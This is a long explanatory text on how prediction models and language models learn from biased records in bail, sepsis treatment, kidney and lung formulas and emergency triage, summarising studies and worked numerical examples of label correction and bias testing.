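Bail is a convenient case because a defendant in jail cannot miss court, which leaves the risk of releasing him as the only unknown. Choosing a treatment is different because a doctor needs to know how the patient would do with each available option, and predicting the severity of the illness is not enough.

Reinforcement learning tries to find the series of actions that leads to the best final result. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) applied it to sepsis in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Their system, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. They trained it on about 17,000 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on about 79,000 from a separate database covering many American hospitals.

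They divided each patient's treatment into four-hour steps. At every step, the patient's measurements put them in one of 750 states, and the doctor's choice counted as one of 25 actions (five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor). The system received 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. It learned a value for each action in each state:

value of an action = average of [points received now + 0.99 × value of the state that follows]

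Suppose that in some late state, 85 percent of patients survived after a high dose of vasopressor and 75 percent after a low dose. The high dose scores 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70 points and the low dose 50, so the system ranks the high dose higher. It also credits earlier actions that tend to lead to this state with the state's value, reduced slightly for each step.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations, and the researchers estimated that its policy was reliably better than the doctors'.

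The matching result is weaker evidence than it looks. A patient who is recovering needs little fluid and no vasopressor, and the doctor and the software will probably agree on that. The patients they disagree about are likely to be the difficult ones, who die more often regardless of treatment.

Hidden severity causes a problem similar to the tattoo. High doses will seem to cause deaths if doctors give them to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, but will seem to save lives if doctors withhold treatment from patients who are already dying. We can't tell from the records alone which is happening.

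The estimate of the policy's overall value has a separate weakness. Since nobody had treated patients as the AI Clinician would, the researchers had to reweight the recorded patients so that those whose treatment resembled its recommendations counted for more. Each patient's weight is a product over all the steps:

weight = (AI's probability of the first dose / doctors' probability of it) × (the same ratio for the second dose) × …

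One clear disagreement can bring the whole product close to zero. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour steps. If doctors chose the recommended dose 70 percent of the time at each step, independently, only about 16 patients in 10,000 would receive the recommended dose at every step. The result can therefore depend on a handful of patients, even in a large database.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns about all of these problems and advises readers to ask whether a system had the information that doctors acted on, how many patients the evaluation effectively used, and whether the recommendations make clinical sense. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-wrote it.

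Only a trial could show whether following the AI Clinician saves lives. By early 2025, its developers had studied how intensive-care doctors respond to its suggestions in simulated cases, but they had not published a randomized trial of its advice in real patients. The evidence for Islam's septic-shock methods, published in 2026, also comes only from recorded decisions.

The sepsis software that hospitals do use mostly predicts who is ill and leaves the treatment to doctors, and its results are mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites one warning system whose introduction coincided with lower mortality. It also cites an outside test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, in which the model raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis.

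### Outcomes can be biased too

The most common objection to outcome prediction is that human decisions also affect outcomes. Police decide whom to rearrest, and a patient's medical costs depend on access to care, so a model that avoids copying one practitioner's prejudice can still learn another's.

For bail, a partial answer is to train on an outcome that the police do not control. The New York model learned from missed court dates, which the court records itself. Its features still included prior arrests, but these affect the score only to the extent that they predict missed dates. If heavy policing gives someone a long arrest record without making him less likely to come to court, training should reduce the weight on that record. It can do this only if the file contains something that distinguishes him from other people with long records.

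Judges may also care about things the model ignores, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. For example, a model would be no improvement if it reduced missed court dates by releasing people who were likely to attend court but also likely to be violent. To check for this problem, they trained separate models on different outcomes and tested how using each model would affect the other outcomes if the number of people in jail stayed the same.

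| What the model learned to predict | Change in missed court dates | Change in all rearrests | Change in rearrests for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | −24.7% | −11.1% | −13.3% |
| Any rearrest | −15.0% | −17.7% | −40.9% |
| Rearrest for murder, rape or robbery | −3.4% | −8.4% | −57.3% |

Every model did better than the judges in every column, so the judges' decisions were not a sensible compromise between these aims. But the training target makes a large difference. A court that cared most about serious violence would lose most of the possible benefit by training its model on missed court dates. The last two columns count arrests, so they would reflect any bias in whom the police arrest.

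The researchers had no data on jobs or families, which judges might also have wanted to protect. As indirect evidence, they cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave risk-based guidelines to half of 16 judges, chosen at random. Those judges' decisions agreed with the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing everything they cared about would have had no reason to change. This is fairly weak support, because the judges may just have deferred to official advice. Kleinberg and colleagues accept the objection outright for sentencing, where judges have several aims.

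In medicine, the first difficulty is defining the outcome. Obermeyer and Mullainathan point out that a developer predicting heart attacks has to choose a recorded variable to represent them, such as a raised troponin level or a particular pattern on the electrocardiogram. A label based on troponin alone would still depend on which patients doctors suspected enough to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore followed patients after they left and counted deaths as well as later heart problems. Deaths are recorded whether or not a doctor suspected a heart problem, although some may have had other causes.

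Pain reports can be criticized as subjective, since people may describe the same pain differently. Pierson and colleagues reply that their network was given only the X-ray. It therefore cannot learn differences in reported pain whose causes don't show in the image. Pain also matters to patients, and relieving it is a main reason for replacing a knee, so reported pain is closer to the goal of treatment than the expert's grade is.

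## Correcting biased or missing labels

Pierson and colleagues could train their model on pain because the patients had already reported it. Often the records contain no better label, so developers have to repair the labels they have or collect new ones. Every method adds an assumption about how the records became biased or incomplete, and developers usually can't check that assumption from the records alone.

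### Estimating results for untested patients

When developers label untested patients as healthy, the labels partly reflect doctors' testing habits. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, replace those labels with estimates. Their method needs each patient's features and group, whether a doctor ordered the test, and the result if there was one.

It starts with two models. One predicts illness and learns only from tested patients. The other predicts how likely a doctor was to test each patient. The algorithm then alternates between two steps, as Dawid and Skene's does. First, tested patients keep their results, while each untested patient gets the illness model's current estimate as a label, say 0.3 instead of 0. Then the illness model trains again on everyone. For an untested patient, its penalty is:

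penalty = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) − q log(1 − p × t)

Here q is the estimated label, p is the new prediction and t is the chance that a doctor would have ordered the test. The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps p close to q. The last term lowers p, and does so more when t is high. With q at 0.3, the best value of p is about 0.24 if t is 0.8 and about 0.29 if t is 0.2. The last term is meant to offset the fact that records tend to show more illness among the people doctors test most.

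The method assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same risk, regardless of their group or whether anyone tested them. This assumption fails if doctors order tests for patients who look grey and sweaty but nobody records those signs. The method also can't learn much about a kind of patient whom doctors never test.

Chang and Wiens first used simulated patients, so they knew who was ill. In one setting, doctors tested a quarter of the patients and were twice as likely to test the group with half as much illness. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657, and the new method raised this to 0.787. Dropping the untested patients gave a higher median, 0.815, but its AUC fell to 0.623 in the worst simulation, compared with 0.768 for the new method. When doctors tested very few people, no method removed much of the bias.

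The clinical test used data from 5,301 Black and white patients in MIMIC-III to predict which of them would soon develop sepsis. About 90 percent had had the relevant blood test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct, then hid some of them according to invented testing rules. When one group was 1.5 times as likely to be tested, the new method reached an AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on all the true labels. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller racial gaps in performance, though one of those ranked patients worse than chance. The new method recovered most of the performance lost by hiding labels, but even 0.633 is a weak score, and the invented rules may not match how real doctors choose whom to test.

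### Trusting experts only where they agree

Sometimes the recorded outcome is too narrow. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which of about 15,000 calls a year need a home visit. They use a model that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. Many children at risk need some other kind of help, and the model's label counts them as negatives.

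The hotline workers may recognise those children. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses experts' decisions as labels where the experts agree and recorded outcomes everywhere else. The method requires a record of who made each decision, in addition to the features, decisions and outcomes.

Since only one worker handles each call, nobody can measure agreement directly. The researchers train a model to predict the decisions and pick out the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95 percent. Such a prediction might reflect the habits of a single worker who takes all the weekend calls, so they calculate how much it would change if each worker's cases counted slightly more. They discard cases where the prediction depends on one or a few people. For the remaining cases, they use the workers'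 usual decision as the label, and they train a final model on the mixture of labels.

This method can fill gaps that the previous one cannot. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no results to learn from, but their unanimous decision not to test can serve as a label. The label is good only if the doctors are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show whether they are.

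They tested the idea with the Boston emergency records and 20 simulated triage experts. Patients needed priority if they would be admitted to hospital, were in severe pain or were over 65, but the recorded outcome covered only admission. The table gives AUCs for predicting who really needed priority.

| Simulated experts | Model trained on outcomes | Model trained on decisions | Combined method |
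|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, except for guessing about younger patients without pain who will be admitted | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80 percent of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The combined method handled a prejudice that half the experts held, and one that all of them acted on most of the time, because neither made their decisions predictable enough to pass the 95 percent cutoff. Decisions did pass when all the experts always acted on a prejudice, so the method relies most on biased decisions when the bias is universal and consistent.

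The researchers suggest checking how much the experts' labels change the gap between groups, because a large change can be a warning sign. In the last row, women's selection rate fell by 59 percentage points relative to men's. But it also fell by 10 to 21 points in scenarios where the combined method was at least as accurate as the outcome model. Some changes are also desirable. For example, replacing medical cost with a better measure of illness should change the racial gap. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether a given change is desirable.

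On the real hotline records, the combined method was better at picking out high-risk cases that the removal label missed.

### Reweighting towards a fairness rule

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2020) reweight the training examples without changing their labels. A developer supplies the features, the labels, each person's group and a fairness rule, such as equal rates of positive predictions. The algorithm trains a model and measures how far it breaks the rule. It then gives more weight to positive examples from the group with too few positive predictions and less weight to that group's negative examples, and does the opposite for the other group. It retrains the model and repeats these steps until the model meets the rule.

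Jiang and Nachum prove that this is equivalent to training on the true labels if the true labels satisfy the fairness rule and the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. If the rule requires equal rates, the second condition means that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group.

In the earlier example, doctors tested two equally sick groups at different rates, so the records showed disease in 16 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. Reweighting can bring both rates to roughly 13 percent by counting each positive example from A about 0.8 times as much as a negative one, and each positive example from B about 1.3 times as much. This closes the gap between the groups, but both rates are still below the true rate of 20 percent because reweighting can't restore cases that nobody found.

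If doctors had tested everyone, and 16 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B really had the disease, the records and the weights would be the same. The method would erase a real difference and underestimate the risk for group A. A uniform factor also ignores how prejudice varies within a group. If doctors overlook heart attacks mainly in women without chest pain, a correction for women as a whole would be too small for those women and too large for the rest.

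### Asking experts what would have happened

After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. A model trained on data that labels these deaths as failures to recover will partly learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support. If doctors then follow its predictions, they will withdraw life support from similar patients, whose deaths will appear to confirm the predictions.

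*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one American hospital. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital. It was unclear for the other 1,429, usually because doctors had withdrawn treatment, and otherwise because of organ failure or another arrest. Three to five experts had read a summary of each unclear case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued, on a seven-step scale from no chance to better than even.

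The researchers converted these ratings to probabilities and averaged them for each patient. Their model then minimised:

error on known outcomes + λ × (prediction − experts' average)²

A larger λ pulls predictions for the unclear cases closer to the experts' estimates. In both "pull" models below, the researchers also gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

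| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Decision trees with experts' averages as labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Moderate pull | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong pull | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The models' AUCs are almost identical, so a hospital that compared only how well they ranked patients would have no reason to prefer one. But the first model had learned from a group in which 68 percent recovered, and it gave the unclear cases far higher chances of recovery than the experts did, who mostly estimated 1 percent or less.

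Agreeing with the experts made the pull models much less accurate on known outcomes. Giving every patient with a known outcome a 68 percent chance would produce a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than either pull model achieved. The strong pull also pushed nearly all the unclear cases towards zero, including patients whom every expert had given more than a 1 percent chance. Using the experts' averages as ordinary labels looks like the better compromise here.

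Shen and colleagues stress that the experts may be wrong, so estimates closer to theirs are not necessarily closer to the truth. The method would fail if the experts shared the treating doctors' pessimism. This is a real risk because experts learn from experience, and if hospitals routinely withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, few experts will have seen such a patient recover.

### Correcting annotators with known answers

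Some errors are easier to fix because the developer can check people's answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who sort pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and other cells. When blasts are rare, people become too ready to say a cell is not a blast. In an earlier experiment where 10 percent of the pictures showed blasts, individual students missed 51 percent of them. Because this was more than half, majority votes missed even more.

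The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20 percent of the images that needed labels. A third of the images users saw came from a separate set with known answers, and the app told users whether they had labelled those correctly. Blasts made up 20 percent of this feedback set for some users and 50 percent for others. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

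Balanced feedback made users miss fewer blasts and raise more false alarms, although the images that needed labels had not changed. The researchers also corrected the probabilities after the fact, using the formula:

log-odds of corrected answer = α × log-odds of original answer + β

They chose α and β to fit the images with known answers, then applied the formula to the rest. If α and β were both 1, for example, an answer of 30 percent would become 54 percent, turning a no into a yes.

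When blasts were rare in the feedback, applying the correction to each user separately raised the share of blasts they missed from 35–40 percent to about 60 percent. A user who can barely tell the cells apart should give most of them a probability near 20 percent, which counts as a no, so the blasts among them are missed. Epping and colleagues add that each user saw too few known answers for a stable correction.

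Averaging nine of the corrected answers still missed about 55 percent of the blasts, but the averages were predictably wrong. In one example dataset, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29 and 43 percent were actually blasts. A second correction, applied to the averages, cut misses to about 9 percent, compared with 28 percent for yes-or-no votes, and kept false alarms to only 3 percent. Among image-recognition models trained on labels from the rare-blast feedback condition, those trained on the twice-corrected labels also missed the fewest blasts. The researchers did not try correcting the average of the original answers, so the first correction may have been unnecessary.

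This assumes that annotators make the same kinds of mistake on cases with known answers as on the rest. If annotators underrate only group B, a single α and β for everyone will correct B too little and A too much. The known answers may also come from an unusual set of patients. A hospital that used its past test results, for example, would be checking annotators mainly against patients whom doctors already suspected of being ill.

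### Reporting a range

A developer who trusts none of these assumptions can still calculate the range of disease rates consistent with the records. In the testing example, doctors left 200 people in group A untested. The group's rate would be 16 percent if none of them had the disease and 36 percent if all of them did. For group B, with 500 people untested, the range is 10 to 60 percent. Because the ranges overlap, the records can't show which group is sicker, but they are enough for some decisions. If testing is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 8 percent, the hospital should test both groups, since both rates must be above that.

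Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this reasoning to the choice between algorithms. They ask whether an existing algorithm is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier", meaning that no alternative would improve its fairness or its accuracy for one group without making something else worse. They use each person's features and group, the existing algorithm, and outcomes for the people selected by earlier decisions.

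Their procedure checks every way the missing outcomes could have turned out. If the algorithm falls short of the frontier in all of them, it constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. A court could adopt such a replacement without knowing how the defendants it jailed would have behaved if released. The result applies only when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference between groups in how often people receive a given decision.

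The approach may be inconclusive. When many outcomes are missing, almost any algorithm could be on the frontier, depending on what those outcomes would have been. To get a single answer, the researchers have to assume, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for jailed defendants, that people with similar files behave alike whether or not their outcomes are recorded. As of October 2026, the method had not been applied to real data.

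### Race in clinical formulas

Some racial differences in medical records come from formulas that deliberately adjusted for race. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The equations that American guidelines once recommended gave Black patients higher estimates than other patients with the same test result. If a model uses these estimates as features or labels, the adjustment enters its data as if it were a measured difference in kidney function.

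The adjustment could delay treatment. Patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their score falls to 20. A widely used equation from 2009 raised Black patients' estimates by about 16 percent, so a score of 18 became roughly 21, too high to qualify. According to Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the equations contributed to late referrals to specialists and late placement on the transplant waiting list.

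A new equation for estimating kidney function without race appeared in 2021. Durham (2025) reports that the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the transplant system, banned race-based estimates in July 2022. The new equation could not fix waiting times that the old one had already shortened, so in January 2023 the network also told transplant programmes to find the affected Black patients and correct their records.

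More than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Boston Medical Center, whose researchers helped lead the analysis, says the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The analysis compared transplant rates before and after the change, so other developments may have contributed. Researchers at CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, found that only 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received a correction over the following year.

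Changing the equation also affects other patients and decisions. Medical Xpress (2022) reported an estimate that 1.47 million adults who are not Black might no longer need adjusted doses of certain drugs. Critics of removing race from the equation worried that doctors would overestimate the severity of Black patients' kidney disease. MDedge, a medical news site, quotes a 2020 commentary that called for a "more cautious approach" and suggested some use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood that indicates kidney function. A more informative blood test would reduce the need for any racial adjustment.

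Lung tests raise a similar problem. They compare how much air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected for a healthy person, and many use a lower expected amount for Black patients. Suppose a man breathes out 3 litres when the standard expected amount is 4, and so scores 75 percent. If the formula lowers the expected amount to 3.4 litres because he is Black, he scores 88 percent and looks healthier. Durham notes that the higher score can make it harder to join the waiting list for a transplant. The American Thoracic Society has urged doctors to replace race-based lung evaluation, according to the public radio station WHYY.

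KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. But McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports uneven progress with the 2021 kidney equation, and Durham found many doctors and hospitals fighting to keep racial adjustments.

Keeping race in a model can be statistically justified. In 2024, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson examined predictions of colorectal cancer, for which family history is an important warning sign. Medical records capture that history less reliably for Black patients, so a record showing no family history is weaker evidence that they are at low risk.

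In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 Black patients and 200 of 1,000 white patients have an affected relative. Their risk of cancer is 10 percent, and everyone else's is 2 percent. If the records miss half of the Black patients' family histories, then 900 Black patients appear to have none, and their average risk is 2.9 percent. The 800 white patients who appear to have none have a risk of 2 percent. A model that doesn't use race would estimate a risk of about 2.5 percent for everyone with no recorded family history, which is too low for the Black patients and too high for the white ones.

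Zink and colleagues found this pattern in a study of nearly 78,000 American adults. Family history predicted cancer less well for Black participants, and a model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved the predictions and placed more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening. Removing race would have held back care in this case, whereas including it did so in the kidney formula.

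The cancer model could learn the right adjustment because it trained on later diagnoses. If doctors also missed more cancers in Black patients, the same procedure could underestimate those patients' risk, and adding race would then make the model worse. Recording family history properly would remove the need to use race to make up for gaps in those records.

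## What language models inherit

Developers can relabel or reweight a table of past cases, but a language model learns mostly from ordinary prose, which has no column of labels to correct. Developers first train the model on text by both good and bad writers, then train it further on answers written or graded by people they have chosen.

### From everyone's text to experts' grades

Pretraining, the first stage, is imitation learning on a vast scale. The model learns to predict the next word in text from many sources. For a medical question, these might include textbooks, journal articles, patient forums and advertisements for supplements. Developers train it with the same cross-entropy penalty they use for a model of doctors' decisions, so it learns roughly how often writers continue a passage in each way.

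In the second stage, experts may write answers for the model to copy, which is imitation learning from a selected group. Developers can also have the model write several answers to a question, ask experts to grade them, and make the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common method maximises the average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the pretrained model. If the training works perfectly, the result is:

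new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose a pretrained model recommends a scan for 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women with the same symptoms, and painkillers for the rest. The table shows the effect of grading with β = 0.5.

| Graders' opinion | Scans for men | Scans for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers are equally good | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| The scan is 1 point better | 92% | 83% | 9 points |

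In the first row, the graders leave the gap unchanged. A grader who sees one patient at a time could find every answer reasonable and never notice that men and women get different advice. Grading also adds little new knowledge, since an answer the pretrained model almost never gives will stay rare unless its score is very high.

Grading has one advantage over copying experts' answers. Physicians can often recognise a better answer than the one they would have written, so a model trained on their grades could outperform them. But the model still learns to write answers its graders approve of, even when their judgment is wrong.

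### How often physicians disagree

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical chatbots, shows how consistent such grades are. Physicians graded the chatbots' answers on criteria such as whether the answer refers an emergency to hospital or asks for missing information. Developers can use such grades to train models as well as to test them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Usually, two physicians graded each answer on a given criterion.

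The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They passed 77 percent of the answers overall, and two people passing answers at random at that rate would disagree about 35 percent of the time. So the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but much less often than one might hope from a panel of experts.

The identity of the physician explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in grades, and dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. These figures measure differences in how lenient the physicians were, so they don't show that all were equally good at grading. As with the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia, people with the same overall rate can differ in skill. Two physicians who each pass 77 percent of answers could disagree about many borderline ones, with the same physician right every time, and the grades alone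 wouldn't show which one.

Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed mostly about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a 20 percent chance to 39 percent. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Developers could therefore get more consistent grades by writing fuller cases, although graders who agree can still be wrong.

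*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical models, had two separate groups of physicians grade the same answers to 250 cases. Agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven. The hardest answers to grade were often plausible but vague about things like when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid.

Grading of this kind probably removes obvious mistakes well, much as low-temperature sampling removed blunders from the chess models' play. It is less useful for close decisions, where an outstanding specialist might differ from a competent one.

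Many criteria also come from guidelines rather than any physician's personal skill. HealthBench Professional, a newer test, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, each with its own physician-written criteria. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), its scoring adjusts for answer length because length can sway automated graders. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compares 985 of the test's clinical criteria with published guidelines. The guidelines supported about 89 percent of the criteria and contradicted 28 of them, or 3 percent. A language model did most of the matching, and the researchers estimate that at most 3 percent of its classifications were wrong.

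A model trained on such criteria would mostly learn to follow guidelines. That could make it better than the average doctor, because many doctors don't always follow them. The training would not teach the model what the best doctors do in cases the guidelines don't cover, or whether patients who followed its advice recovered.

### Changing one detail about a patient

A bias may not show in any single answer, so researchers often give a model two versions of a case that differ in only one detail about the patient. In the 2025 *Nature Medicine* study behind Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine language models this way. They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, keeping the clinical facts the same, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

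According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients.

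The imaging result resembles the familiar human pattern of giving richer patients more care, but the extra urgency for Black patients is the opposite of the familiar racial bias. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, but later tests have also found biases in both directions.

In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three commercial models, changing only the patient's age and sex. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to the emergency room.

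| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models rated the symptoms as similarly severe for both sexes. For young women, however, they tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension (a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age) and recommended an ordinary doctor's appointment. For men, they included a tumour or other growth among the possible causes. This difference disappeared at age 65.

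The diagnosis is a reasonable guess for a young woman, since the condition is more common in that group. The models' mistake was to discount dangerous explanations because they weren't the most likely one. Wong notes that human doctors have shown similar biases. The study used only one set of symptoms, with 30 trials per model for each type of patient, so the gaps could be much smaller for other complaints. All three companies have also released newer models since June.

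Models can also repeat human patterns in the treatment of pain. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three popular Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

### Inherited bias and overcorrection

The clearest evidence of bias in the opposite direction comes from *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026). The study tested five open models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) on 120 emergency cases from the Boston hospital's triage data, varying only the patient's stated race. Each model assigned a level on the Emergency Severity Index and made five other decisions, such as whether to order imaging.

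Working alone, the five models gave the Black and white versions of a patient different triage levels in 6 to 11 percent of comparisons. In total, they rated the Black version more urgent in 462 of these comparisons and the white version more urgent in 112. MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical material, was close to the average, rating the Black version more urgent in 93 comparisons and the white version in 24.

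The researchers then built teams from five copies of the same model. The copies answered independently, read some or all of each other's answers over two rounds of discussion, and passed their answers to a final step that produced the team's decision. In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the team still rated Black patients as more urgent on average, although developers hope such teams will cancel out individual errors.

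The average gap was between 0.02 and 0.07 triage levels, equivalent to moving 2 to 7 patients in every 100 up by one level. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the gap after discussion was at least as large as in the independent answers. One would expect this from shared bias, since five copies of one model tend to be biased in the same direction. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version a level more urgent than the white version. The other two had given both versions the same level but switched to the majority's view after the first round.

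Much of the medical evidence on human bias shows Black patients getting less care than they need, so these models were probably not just copying doctors' treatment decisions. One possible explanation is that developers train models not to discriminate, and this training could make them lean too far towards groups that have suffered discrimination. Another is that the models inherited the bias from writing about inequality in their pretraining text. Journal articles and news reports often describe Black patients as sicker or undertreated, so a model could learn to associate the word "Black" with urgent need.

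One of the study's experiments offers some support for overcorrection. When the researchers told every copy to recognise and correct its own bias, the gap in favour of Black patients grew in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, it rose from an average of 0.033 levels to 0.078. The instruction seems to have shifted the models towards Black patients, whichever group they had favoured before. This doesn't prove that the original gap had the same cause. Comparing each model before and after its second stage of training would test that more directly. If the gap appeared only afterwards, the later training would be the cause.

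The models were about equally accurate for both versions, but accuracy here means agreement with the triage level the nurse recorded, which does not show which patients got the right priority. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the nurses had, so rating Black patients as more urgent brought most of the models slightly closer to the nurses' ratings. If the nurses had underrated how urgently Black patients needed care, a model that matched the nurses perfectly would still leave those patients waiting too long.

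Wang and colleagues argue that it is harmful to give extra urgency to a group, even one that has often received too little care, because doing so uses up limited staff time and can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions. When two patients are equally ill, moving one up the queue because of race also makes the other wait longer. The extra urgency would do little for the Black patients whom hospitals have neglected, unless they were the ones moved up.

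### Details that push patients down the queue

To show that a bias is harmful, researchers need to know which patients really needed help. A study led by Philip Jarrett at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas judged this by what happened to patients later. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the team used emergency records from Stanford and the Boston hospital to pair patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later got much worse. Three open models had to choose which patient to treat first, and with neutral records they chose the one who got worse well over half the time.

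The researchers then added a single detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made every model more likely to choose wrongly and changed a model's choice in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies changed the choice in up to 9.5 percent.

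This looks like inherited bias, because emergency staff also tend to take "frequent flyers" less seriously. Stigmatising wording can bias models in other medical tasks too. Here it did more damage than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, but some of the paired phrases differed in their facts. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes someone in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes someone who may have injected heroin that morning.

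Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' findings, because the test was designed to find sick patients losing their place in the queue. The researchers added these details to the patient who would deteriorate, so a label that raised that patient's priority would have made the model more likely to choose correctly, and the test would not have counted this as harm.

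Comments from other people can also sway a model. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a health advice service OpenAI launched in January 2026, may fail to send users with serious conditions to emergency care. The website datadrivenmed reports that when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the chance of a changed recommendation in borderline cases rose from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. Most changes were towards less urgent care. The patient's race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

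Both October 2026 studies, Wang's and Jarrett's, used open models. Wang and colleagues ran theirs on local computers so that no text based on patient records would reach an outside company. That precaution makes sense, but results from these open models may not apply to the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### Sentencing the same defendant twice

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial, and excluded crimes for which a detail was legally relevant. They then tested 16 language models on the resulting 177,100 versions of the cases.

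On average, changing one detail altered the model's sentence in more than 15 percent of cases. Some of these changes may have been random, since a model can give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of 0. The researchers therefore tested whether each detail consistently made sentences longer or shorter. They made 96 comparisons for each model, and about five of these would appear significant at the usual 5 percent threshold by chance alone. Of the 15 models they tested at a temperature of 0, 14 had more significant biases than chance could plausibly explain.

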